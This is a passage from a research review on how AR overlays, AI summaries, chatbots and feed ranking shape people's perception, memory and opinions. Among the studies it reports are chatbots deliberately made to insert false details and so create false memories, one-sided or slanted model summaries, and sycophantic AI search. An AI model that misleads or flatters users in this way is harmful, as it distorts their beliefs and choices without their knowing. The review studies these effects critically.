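Rosenberg writes that a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could prevent distal attribution, so that people no longer accepted interactive virtual objects as part of a real environment. He cites his short 1994 paper on matching touch and sound at a virtual wall. His 1993 wall experiment compared types of wall by touch alone, so it isn't the source of this finding.

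The 1994 paper seems to be weaker support than the sentence suggests. It studied touch and sound, so it does not establish a limit for sight. *The Effect of Force Feedback on Video Gamers' Performance* (Jeong, 2013) also gives a different number, summarising the study as an experiment with 20 people in which the delay could reach 100 milliseconds before users noticed any distortion. Some participants may have been more sensitive than others, which would explain both numbers, but then 70 milliseconds is not a general threshold.

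Other experiments suggest there may be no single threshold. Altinsoy (2003), in *Perceptual aspects of auditory tactile asynchrony*, found a much narrower range for touch and sound. *HaptoFlow* (2026) collects results for sight and touch from several devices, and the results vary fivefold.

| Senses compared | Device or setting | Approximate limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch and sound | Virtual wall | 100 ms | Jeong |
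| Touch and sound | Judging whether the two are simultaneous | Sound 26 ms early to 51 ms late | Altinsoy |
| Sight and touch | Glove in virtual reality | 100 ms | *HaptoFlow* |
| Sight and touch | Finger device, tabletop projection | 100 ms | *HaptoFlow* |
| Sight and touch | Finger device, image in mid-air | 110 ms | *HaptoFlow* |
| Sight and touch | Stylus, tabletop projection | 160 ms | *HaptoFlow* |
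| Sight and touch | Arm device, tabletop projection | 500 ms | *HaptoFlow* |

These limits mostly describe when people notice a delay or a distortion. Noticing that a virtual wall clicks slightly late is different from no longer perceiving a wall, and both differ from believing that there is no wall. Rosenberg is probably right that poor timing makes virtual objects less convincing, but designers shouldn't treat 70 milliseconds as the point at which the effect stops working.

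The timing of sight, sound and touch also matters less for the visitor than for someone handling virtual objects. A notice on a door makes no sound and she has no reason to touch it, so if her glasses hide it, she won't hear or feel anything that conflicts with the bare door she sees.

### Behaviour after the headset comes off

People sometimes keep treating a virtual person as real after the person disappears from view. In *Social Interaction in Augmented Reality* (Miller, Jun and colleagues, 2019), participants wearing an AR headset met a virtual person sitting on one of two chairs, and the researchers then asked them to take a seat. Nobody who kept the headset on sat on the virtual person's chair. In a separate group that took the headset off before choosing, most people still avoided that chair.

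The participants probably didn't think an invisible person was still sitting there. They may have acted out of habit or politeness, or guessed what the researchers were interested in. With two chairs to choose from, about half would avoid the virtual person's chair by chance, so the relevant result is how far the share who avoided it exceeded 50%.

Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat behaviour as a measure of belief. Turner imagined a device that brings litter into sharp focus for a visitor who already thinks a city is dirty. If the litter were virtual, she might keep avoiding the street after taking the device off, even though she knew the pavement was clean. The device would then have affected where she went, and so what she learned about the city, without giving her a false belief about litter.

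In another experiment, Miller and colleagues found that a virtual person's presence helped participants with an easy task and hindered them with a hard one. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern with human onlookers. A virtual companion could therefore make it harder for the visitor to work out an unfamiliar bus timetable, even if everything the companion told her was true.

### When a label contradicts a person

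*May I Still Define Myself?* (Rixen, Funk and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would go by what a man said about himself or by a label beside his head. The man introduced himself as a bartender, while the label described him as unemployed.

The researchers analysed the answers of 30 people in the United States who took part in an online study. Without wearing a headset, participants imagined they were at a conference with a future AR device that recognised faces, and watched 20-second videos in which strangers introduced themselves. A label showed each stranger's name, age, profession and interests. In one video, the label matched what the man said. In the other, he said he was a bartender or a salesman, but the label showed "Unemployed". The researchers varied which actor appeared in which version and which version came first.

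After each video, participants wrote down what they had learned about the man. When the label matched what the man said, all 30 gave the right profession. When the two conflicted, 14 repeated the label, eight repeated what the man had said and eight gave both.

Rixen and colleagues describe the 14 as believing the device, but the study doesn't establish that. They did not measure whether participants noticed the conflict, and some may have read the label without listening closely. The task encouraged this, because the label stayed in view while the man said his profession only once. The label was also the only source for his surname and interests, and every participant remembered at least one of those. Someone who wrote "unemployed" may have given the answer that was easiest to remember.

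The choice of profession also matters because people sometimes hide that they are out of work, so a participant who did notice the conflict could easily explain why the man might be lying. A label that said "chef" would have given them less reason to doubt him.

The sample is also small. Fourteen of the 30 participants is 47%, but the share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. Among the 22 who gave only one answer, 14 gave the label's and eight gave the man's. If they had all chosen by tossing a coin, a result at least this favourable to the label would occur about one time in seven. The safest conclusion is that participants didn't reliably favour the man's own account, which is still troubling because he was a far better source on his job than the device was.

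The conflict had no detectable effect on how comfortable participants felt or how sympathetic they found the man. So the visitor might come away with the wrong idea of someone without any awkwardness in the conversation to alert her. The man would lose out too, because he can't see the label and so doesn't know there is anything to correct.

Participants became more cautious when the researchers told them about the false label. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that they would use such technology was 4.65, compared with 3.94 when the question mentioned that false information was possible in rare cases. Many people would apparently still consider using a device they knew could be wrong.

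### Accurate cues and missed objects

An accurate cue can also cause mistakes by drawing attention away from everything else. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) studied this in *Target Cuing in Visual Search*. Participants wore a see-through display on their heads and searched for targets hidden in a landscape. The display showed them where to look for some of the targets. These cues helped people find expected targets but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. The cues caused fewer of these misses when they appeared on a hand-held display.

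The participants' mistake was closer to treating the cues as complete, which is slightly different from overreliance in the sense of following a wrong output. A visitor whose glasses highlight kerbs and bollards may step around every one of them and still walk into a cyclist. She would be assuming, often without being aware of it, that there is nothing in her way where nothing is highlighted.

The result supports the earlier worry that a bright label on a café draws attention away from the unlabelled door beside it. However, the participants were doing a demanding search, and a tourist strolling through a town has more attention to spare. The comparison with the hand-held display suggests that the problem depends partly on how a device presents its cues, which designers can change.

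### Objects that come back to mind

Advertisers would like people to keep thinking of their products after an advertisement ends, and people don't fully control what they remember. Petiot, Sauzeon and Dragicevic (2025), in *The Effect of Augmented Reality on Involuntary Autobiographical Memory*, tested whether people involuntarily remember objects shown in augmented reality more often than objects shown on an ordinary screen.

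Their 33 participants walked along a corridor with a smartphone and stopped at 16 markers. At each one, the phone displayed a virtual object, such as a watering can, for 30 seconds. Eight objects appeared in AR, so that on the phone's screen they seemed to be standing in the corridor, and participants could walk around them. The other eight appeared on a plain grey background, and participants could turn them with a finger. The researchers swapped the two sets for half the participants, so that differences in how memorable the objects were wouldn't distort the comparison.

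Participants thought they were helping to improve museum visits. They then walked the same route without the objects, counting beeps played through headphones and noting any stray thoughts. The dull counting was meant to let their minds wander while keeping them too busy to search their memories on purpose.

The 33 participants reported 224 thoughts. Of these, 26 were about the objects, with 20 about objects shown in AR and six about the others. After allowing for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that AR produced 2.3 times as many involuntary memories, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.6. The result depended heavily on two people, who mentioned nine and 11 objects, while 27 participants mentioned none. Those two may have been trying to remember the objects. When the researchers left out the pair's memories and others that looked deliberate, the evidence weakened,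 and in one version of the analysis it disappeared.

A second experiment gave a firmer result. The researchers explained involuntary memories before the second walk and asked participants to report any that involved the objects. The 20 people included in the analysis reported 82 memories of AR objects and 32 of the others, an estimated ratio of 2.5, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.9. The explanation may have helped participants notice passing thoughts that they would otherwise have forgotten. It may also have led them to search for such memories, though the researchers had not told participants that they expected more memories of AR objects.

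This second experiment took place in two adjacent rooms, and the timing of participants' memories suggests why AR might have this effect. AR objects tended to come to mind soon after a participant reached the place where they had appeared, while the link with place was much weaker for the other objects. The rooms seem to have become reminders, as the visitor's bedroom might if she had once seen a virtual lamp beside the bed.

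But the effect didn't show up in daily life. After each experiment, participants kept a diary for four days and recorded involuntary memories of the objects. Across the two experiments, they reported 27 memories of AR objects and 26 of the others. The estimated ratio of AR memories to other memories was 1.2 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, with intervals wide enough to include a doubling in the first and a halving in the second. So the diaries do not rule out an effect, but they suggest it is smaller than in the laboratory.

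One reason could be that most participants didn't go back to the place where they had seen the objects. If so, people who passed through it every day should have had more memories of the objects than people who had been there only once. In the first experiment they had fewer, an average of 0.7 each compared with 1.7 for newcomers. These groups had only 11 and 13 members, so the difference may be due to chance. But psychologists have also found that very familiar places are poor reminders, because people associate them with so many other things, so people might be less likely to remember advertisements they saw in their own bedroom when they are there.

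Even a strong effect would change attention more than belief, because someone can keep thinking of a lamp without believing anything false about it. Still, unwanted thoughts of a product are a plausible example of what Kärki meant by a lack of autonomy of attention, especially if the person agreed to see the advertisement without knowing that she might keep thinking of it afterwards.

### Remembering what was never there

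People may also later remember a virtual lamp as a real one. Petiot and colleagues cite two virtual reality experiments that tested this kind of memory. In the first, from 2001, participants gave the wrong source for 18% of the things they had seen, remembering virtual objects as real or real ones as virtual. A replication in 2024 found 23%. In an AR experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants also confused the two, but less often when they had handled the objects.

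Touching a chair to see whether it is real may therefore settle the question at the time and make the answer easier to remember. A tourist who only glances at things as she walks past gets neither benefit.

Photographs can alter memories of things that people saw correctly the first time. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) divided 200 people into four equal groups. Everyone looked at a set of original images and then did an unrelated task. Next, one group saw the same images again, and a second saw AI-edited versions. A third group saw AI-generated videos made from the original images, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited ones. Finally, participants answered questions about the originals.

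The group that saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the originals again, and their confidence in those memories was 1.19 times as high. Confidence matters because people use it to decide when to check. A visitor who clearly "remembers" a fountain in the square would not look at a map to confirm it, as they might if they were unsure.

The participants had just seen the originals, and only as pictures on a screen. The visitor's memory of a square where she spent an afternoon would probably be harder to change. But she might look at her edited holiday photos many times over several years, while the participants saw the edited versions in a single session. The experiment shows that edited images can distort memory, as conversations with a chatbot can, but it is little guide to how large the effect would be on memories that matter to people.

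### Faces that software has edited

An edited smile is harder to check than an edited landmark, because a smile lasts only a second or two, while a landmark can be revisited. For *Aligning the Smiles of Dating Dyads Causally Increases Attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) built a video-call platform that could change a person's expression in real time, and used it for speed dating. On some dates, the software aligned the two people's smiles, and on others it made them differ. Participants felt more attracted to each other when their smiles were aligned, and none of them realised that the software was changing their faces.

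This experiment comes closest to the kind of editing that should worry the visitor most. The participants talked with a real person, and their impressions of that person could affect what they did next. They paid attention to the face, as people on a date do, but it didn't help them. Because the researchers controlled the smiles, they could conclude that the change caused the attraction, whereas in ordinary conversation people may smile together because they already like each other.

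These results don't show that the participants formed false beliefs. Attraction isn't a belief, and someone may have good reasons for liking a person whose smile the software had adjusted. But people take a smile as evidence of what the other person feels. If a participant thinks "he enjoyed that joke" because the software widened his smile, she is reading a partly artificial face as if it were his own. Speech translation could mislead a listener in the same way by making a polite refusal sound curt.

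As with the hidden funeral notice, it is unclear whether her belief about the joke meets Carter's condition for autonomous belief. She used her own competence at reading faces and could presumably give up the belief if someone told her about the editing, but she had no reason to ask.

Beauty filters also affect judgements of character. In *What Is Beautiful Is Still Good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 individuals with and without an AI beauty filter. People rated the same individuals as more attractive with the filter, and also rated them higher on traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness. Smoothing someone's skin gives no information about their honesty, so the increase in trustworthiness ratings was an error caused by the filter.

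This sample is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The main doubt is whether first impressions from a photograph last once people meet. A rater with nothing else to go on may give an attractive stranger a high score for intelligence, then change their mind within five minutes of talking to them. But where a photograph decides whether people meet at all, as on a dating app, the first impression may be enough to affect the outcome.

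Gulati and colleagues also found that the link between attractiveness and the other traits was weaker among the filtered faces. They suggest that filters could reduce the advantage attractive people usually have. That benefit would depend on nearly everyone using a filter, because if only some people did, they would gain an advantage over everyone else.

### Hidden billboards and settled beliefs

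In *Ad-Blocked Reality*, Katins, Strecker and colleagues (2025) let 18 people try a prototype that blocked advertisements in their physical surroundings. Participants expected it to help them concentrate and reduce stress, but worried about missing important information and feeling isolated. They were divided on whether they would use it. The researchers then surveyed 120 people online about six ways of displaying a blocked advertisement, and found that the display method affected how people would use the blocker and for which kinds of advertisement.

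These opinions about removal come from people who knew it was happening. They are useful to designers, and the worry about missing information is reasonable. But they don't show whether someone who had worn the glasses for a month would still remember that the blank wall used to have something on it.

The experiments on added objects and edited faces have a similar limit. The larger studies were online and covered still images, video clips and opinions, while the AR experiments that involved physical surroundings mostly had a few dozen participants. Rixen and colleagues' videos lasted 20 seconds, and Petiot and colleagues followed people for four days.

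The researchers also measured different things: a repeated job title, a choice of chair, a feeling of attraction, a thought about a watering can. Each of these can change without a lasting change in what the person believes. A belief is settled if the person still holds it the next day, relies on it when something is at stake and doesn't abandon it when first questioned. To test for settled beliefs, researchers would have to ask again later and check whether people change their minds after learning about the editing.

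Researchers could test the effect of hidden notices by sending participants wearing passthrough headsets down a street of shops and hiding the "closed" notices on half of the doors. They would then ask which shops were open and how sure participants were, explain that the headset had hidden some notices, and ask again. The first answers would measure how far the removal had misled people. The second would show whether they could tell which of their beliefs to doubt, though a participant who saw only bare doors might have to doubt them all.

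## Experiments on people who read AI summaries and answers

The effects of an AI summary are easier to test than those of software that hides notices on a street, because researchers can give one group the original text and another the summary, and they know exactly what the software changed.

Suppose the visitor is thinking of taking a boat trip to an island and finds this review:

> The guide knew every bird, and our children loved the seals. The sea was rough and two people were sick. The last boat back leaves at four, not five as the website says. I'd go again, but only on a calm day.

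A summary can mislead a visitor to an island by leaving something out. "Great birds and seals, but a rough crossing" is true, but it doesn't mention the last boat, so she may end up spending the night there.

A summary can also change a text's framing, meaning the tone and emphasis it gives to the facts. For example, this summary of a boat trip review omits nothing important but makes a good day out sound like an ordeal: "The sea was rough, two people were sick, and the website gives the wrong time for the last boat, which leaves at four. The reviewer would return only on a calm day, despite seals that the children loved and a guide who knew every bird."

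Even a fair summary can cause early closure, in which a reader stops searching because the answer is fluent. For example, a visitor might read this summary: "The family enjoyed the trip and would go again on a calm day. The last boat back leaves at four." She has learned what she wanted to know, so she doesn't scroll down to yesterday's review, where someone wrote that the boat is out of service until Friday.

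### One-sided summaries of a two-sided page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested omission in conditions where it should have done fairly little harm. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four in five participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

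Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale, for example from harmful to beneficial. On average, people who saw a benefit summary rated it 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and people who saw a harm summary rated it 0.40 points lower. These differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who read a benefit summary gave a higher rating than the average person who read none.

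The summaries added no facts to the page, and both groups spent about the same time reading it. The summary still shifted their attitudes, even though everyone could see the other side a few lines away. The effect might be larger for someone who hears a summary through audio glasses, because she can't see the other results.

Harm summaries changed what people planned to do and which policies they supported, while benefit summaries had no detectable effect on either. Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes, but the same move made no clear difference for benefit summaries.

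Xu and colleagues used invented web addresses and results that participants couldn't click. Half of the participants finished the study in under five minutes. Someone deciding whether to give raw milk to her child would probably read more carefully.

### The same facts in a different tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models change the tone of what they summarise. They gave several models product reviews and news interviews to summarise, and used software to classify each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 26% of cases.

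A change of classification isn't always a distortion. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The summary leaves out that the customer enjoyed the tablet "most of the time". The software classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative. But the summary correctly includes the customer's decision to return the tablet, which may be what another shopper most needs to know.

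The researchers then tested whether such changes affect readers. They picked examples in which the tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which means summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

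This is a large effect, but it comes from unusual examples. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives a breakdown for four models. Between 1.4% and 2.2% of product reviews changed from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so a typical distorted summary might make shoppers a little less keen to buy. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards.

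Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries by 27 models with those by human writers and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, especially on science and public health.

Framing can also move political opinions when every fact is correct. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read accurate accounts of two little-known events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's entries, and others read summaries GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Everyone then answered questions about strikes and school curricula, and the researchers scored the answers from one (extremely conservative) to five (extremely liberal). The average score was 3.47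 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the AI summaries.

Karell calls the effects modest. The two accounts led readers to slightly different opinions, but the comparison doesn't show which account was slanted, because Wikipedia's entries have a framing too.

Other participants read deliberately slanted summaries written by GPT-4o. The liberal version shifted the opinions of readers of all political views, while the conservative version mostly shifted those of people who were already conservative. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), however, found that participants who interacted with partisan models tended to adopt the model's position even when it conflicted with their own politics.

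In the preregistered experiment *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, biased AI search results strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Sycophancy, or flattering the user, had a smaller effect of its own. People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the biased content, but in several of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, people who trusted AI more were more susceptible. Distrusting AI therefore may not protect people.

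Knowing the subject seems to protect people better. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were influenced less, as were people who knew the health topic before reading a benefit summary. Karell chose obscure events because he expected a short text wouldn't change opinions about famous ones. If this pattern holds generally, AI summaries influence people most when the subject is new to them.

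### Answers that end the search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested what people do when an AI answer is wrong. Ninety participants imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better vehicle was always the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others a tool built on GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of AI search.

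On the first four choices, the tool usually gave correct answers. Its users were right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for search engine users, and took about half as long. For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a vehicle that the tool often got wrong because it confused the cargo space figures for seats up and seats down. Accuracy fell to 47% among the tool's users but was 93% among search engine users.

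Of the 51 people using the tool, 30 asked only one question before making the fifth choice. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle. The people who chose correctly had received correct answers. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again, although the tool had listed a suspiciously small cargo space for a large SUV. Afterwards, the tool's users rated its results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's.

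This looks like overreliance, since participants could see a sign of the error. A second experiment with 120 people supports this interpretation, because it found that many participants could check an answer when something prompted them to. When the tool highlighted doubtful figures in red, 53% to 58% of participants chose correctly on the hard question, compared with 26% without highlighting.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested whether AI answers also end searches in ordinary life. They had 1,065 American Google users install a browser extension for up to two weeks. For one group, the extension hid the AI Overviews that Google displays as summaries on many results pages. It also closed the gap so that the page looked normal. Another group saw Google as usual.

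When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension hid it. The overviews also made people 33% more likely to click on nothing. The two groups searched equally often, so people who saw the overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks with extra searches.

Participants whose overviews were hidden considered information just as easy to find and rated the results just as highly. They generally didn't work out what the extension was doing. But nobody tested what participants had learned, so it is unclear whether the extra clicks left them better informed. Skipping the source of a correct answer to a simple question does very little harm. Readers lose something by skipping sources only if they would have opened a page that changed their minds.

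Some people keep reading and searching after they see an AI answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who used the search box on The Washington Post's website. Some saw ordinary results, and others saw the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit. Readers who got AI answers clicked on ordinary results less often, but they opened cited articles and searched again more often.

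These readers also seemed to encounter a wider range of news. A measure of how many topics each reader's news covered rose from 4.6 to 5.6. They took in 69% more information on the most widely read topics, which is evidence against the worry that AI search leaves people with less in common.

However, the researchers counted an AI answer as consumed when it appeared on the screen. When they counted only the articles people opened, 35% of readers with AI answers reached the most widely read topics, compared with 37% of readers without them. So the apparent gain in common ground depends on whether people read the answers. People searching a newspaper's archive may also be more likely to keep reading than people checking a shop's closing time on Google.

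### Why people stop at one answer

Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for early closure. A search engine ranks documents and leaves users to compare them, while a language model combines its sources into a single answer. Users can still evaluate the answer, but they no longer need to evaluate anything to get one.

A list of search results shows that sources disagree. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. It also cites a large experiment in which adding references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. A reader who sees three citations may therefore stop searching without opening any of them.

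Stopping early could leave someone with correct but shallow knowledge. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic using either a language model or web search, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used the language model wrote less informative advice. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, this was true even when the researchers gave both groups identical facts, so the quality of the search results cannot fully explain the difference.

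infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) also reports that 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice based on language models less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun's explanation is that web search makes people find and combine sources themselves. This fits Matheson's view that people understand a conclusion only if they see how the evidence supports it. But the experiments measured understanding mostly through short pieces of advice that participants wrote. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants received the same payment however good their advice was. People who had used the language model may have known more than they bothered to write down.

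### False details slipped into a conversation

Summaries and answers can also affect how people remember something they have already read. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested this with 180 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the design. Each participant read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom, then did a short unrelated task. The researchers next divided participants into five groups of 36:

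- a control group did nothing further
- one group read an honest AI summary of the article
- one read a summary that mixed false details with true ones
- one discussed the article with an honest chatbot
- one discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details

GPT-4o wrote the summaries and powered the chatbots. Participants were then asked whether each of 15 points, ten genuine and five false, had appeared in the original article.

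People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest genuine ones. They were also less confident about their correct memories than people in the honest groups. The chatbot had therefore both added false details and made people doubt what they had read for themselves.

The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment had about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Xu and colleagues found on attitudes, so the result is weak evidence that misleading summaries are harmless.

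An earlier experiment on witness interviews, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), also found a strong effect of conversation. Participants each had five chances to form a false memory. Those who talked to a generative chatbot formed false memories in 36% of cases, compared with 22% for a misleading survey and 11% in the control group. A chatbot with a fixed script produced no more false memories than the survey. The generated replies therefore seem to matter, perhaps because they can build on what the person has just said.

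In this experiment, the chatbot made people more confident in their false memories. If the visitor's AI assistant casually mentioned "the five o'clock boat", she might later feel sure that the review had said five.

### Readers who end up better informed

Summaries can also help people learn. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people remembered more from summarised texts than from full ones, and were better at applying what they had learned to related subjects. Their own results suggest that summaries can correct mistaken beliefs. For example, health agencies warn against drinking raw milk, so a summary of its harms will probably move someone who thinks it is safe closer to the evidence. But a summary that emphasises the harms of fluoridated water could make someone needlessly afraid of it.

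Several reviews find that students learn more with language models. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials with 955 participants and found that personalised learning aids raised knowledge scores by about half a standard deviation. But results varied so much between trials that a new one could plausibly find harm, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence very low. Tutoring tools also do more than summarise, so these findings may not apply to AI summaries.

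*The calculator analogy* discusses four other reviews, all from 2025, which also associate language models with gains in knowledge. One found that the effects on students' autonomy and agency were smaller and more fragile.

How much an AI tool helps depends on how often it is wrong. In the SUV experiment, its users were three percentage points more accurate on routine choices and 46 points less accurate on the hard one. If these figures held generally, the tool would improve overall accuracy only when fewer than about 6% of questions were hard. The three-point advantage could be due to chance, but the tool saved time, and its users rated the search experience 4.4 out of five on average, compared with 3.1 for people using the search engine. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but people may also check their answers less often.

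### How large the effects are

The table gives results in standard deviations where possible. For the SUV and shopping experiments, which reported percentages, these are approximate conversions based on the odds of each outcome.

| Experiment | Result | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One-sided summary moved attitudes by about 0.4 points out of 6 | 0.25 to 0.27 |
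| *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* | Learning aids raised knowledge scores | 0.5 |
| UC San Diego | 84% would buy after a summary, 52% after the original | 0.9 |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, routine choices | 95% correct with AI, 92% with search | 0.3, could be chance |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, hard choice | 47% correct with AI, 93% with search | 1.5 in favour of search |

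The average scores in Shu and Karell's experiment can't be converted without knowing how widely individual scores varied. But its AI summaries moved readers by 2.5% of the scale's length, compared with almost 8% for Xu and colleagues' one-sided summaries.

The two largest effects come from cases that researchers chose because the AI had made serious errors or drastically changed the tone, so they show what a bad summary or answer can do but are weak evidence about the average one. The effect also depends on the kind of question. Few people know the cargo space of an SUV, so they have no knowledge to check a wrong answer against, whereas most people have some opinion about strikes before they read about one.

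### Whether readers would stand by the change

Most of these experiments measured beliefs or choices within minutes, so they show that a summary can change what people think, but not how long the change lasts. Karell suggests that small effects might add up over many uses, but they might also fade within a day. Even a brief change can matter if someone acts on it immediately. If the visitor reads a gloomy summary and books a museum tour instead of the boat, it makes little difference that she would have felt better about the boat a few hours later.

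The experiments also rarely test whether people would keep their new opinion after learning how the summary differed from the original. This matters for autonomy because a change of opinion can be the person's own or largely the work of whoever wrote the summary. Suppose the visitor decides against the boat and then reads the whole review. If she still doesn't want to go because she hates rough seas, the summary prompted her decision, but she has her own reason for it. If she changes her mind, her decision depended on an emphasis that she didn't choose and wouldn't have accepted. She might also agree that the review is favourable but be unable to overcome her reluctance.

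Measuring accuracy would not distinguish these cases, since there is no correct answer to whether she should take the boat. Asking how she feels about the summary would not be enough either because, as Carter pointed out about beliefs in general, learning where a belief came from upsets some people more easily than others. It would be better to show her what the summary left out or played down, and then ask again about the boat.

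Researchers could do this with little extra work. Xu and colleagues told participants at the end if their search page had contained false information. They could have asked about attitudes again then and a month later.

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read either the full boat review or only the gloomy summary. The first group gives the trip 4.4 points out of six on average, and the second gives it 3.8. The researchers then show the second group the full review and ask for a new rating. If the group's average rises to 4.4, the summary no longer has an effect. If it rises only to 4.1, half of the effect remains. A dislike of rough seas couldn't explain the remaining gap, because random assignment makes people with that dislike about equally common in both groups. Unless reading the review second makes a difference in itself, the gap would show how much the summary still influenced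 people after they had seen everything it was based on.

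## Field experiments on recommender feeds

Some field experiments on social media feeds have run for months, so researchers know more about the lasting effects of feeds than about those of AI summaries. They rarely know whether an AI summary still affects its readers a month later.

### How a feed is ranked

X (formerly Twitter) published the code for its main feed in January 2026, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). X explains in the documentation that the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. An AI model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted combination of these estimates, so a likely "like" raises the score and a likely block lowers it.

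Suppose three posts could go at the top of the visitor's feed: a complaint about tourists, a notice about the ferry and a photo of the harbour. The software estimates the chance that she will like, reply to or hide each one. A like counts for 1 point and a hide for −10. The last two columns show each post's score when a reply counts for 10 points and when it counts for 1.

| Post | Like | Reply | Hide | Score if a reply counts for 10 | Score if a reply counts for 1 |
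|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about tourists | 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Ferry notice | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Harbour photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |

For example, the complaint's first score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.85. When the company lowers the value of a reply from 10 to 1, the order reverses and the photo goes to the top. The visitor's tastes and the posts are the same as before, and nothing in the feed tells her that the weights have changed. Companies often adjust these weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

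A chronological feed needs no such estimates. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, with the newest at the top.

The order of posts in a feed affects which ones people engage with, because people pay more attention to what comes first. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's page of popular posts. Lower-ranked posts got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. Rank didn't affect how relevant, trustworthy or good they thought the posts were.

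### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run two simultaneous experiments without X's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, in each case comparing people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

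Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched averaged 42.5% on a measure of how closely their policy priorities matched those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, compared with 37.8% for people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

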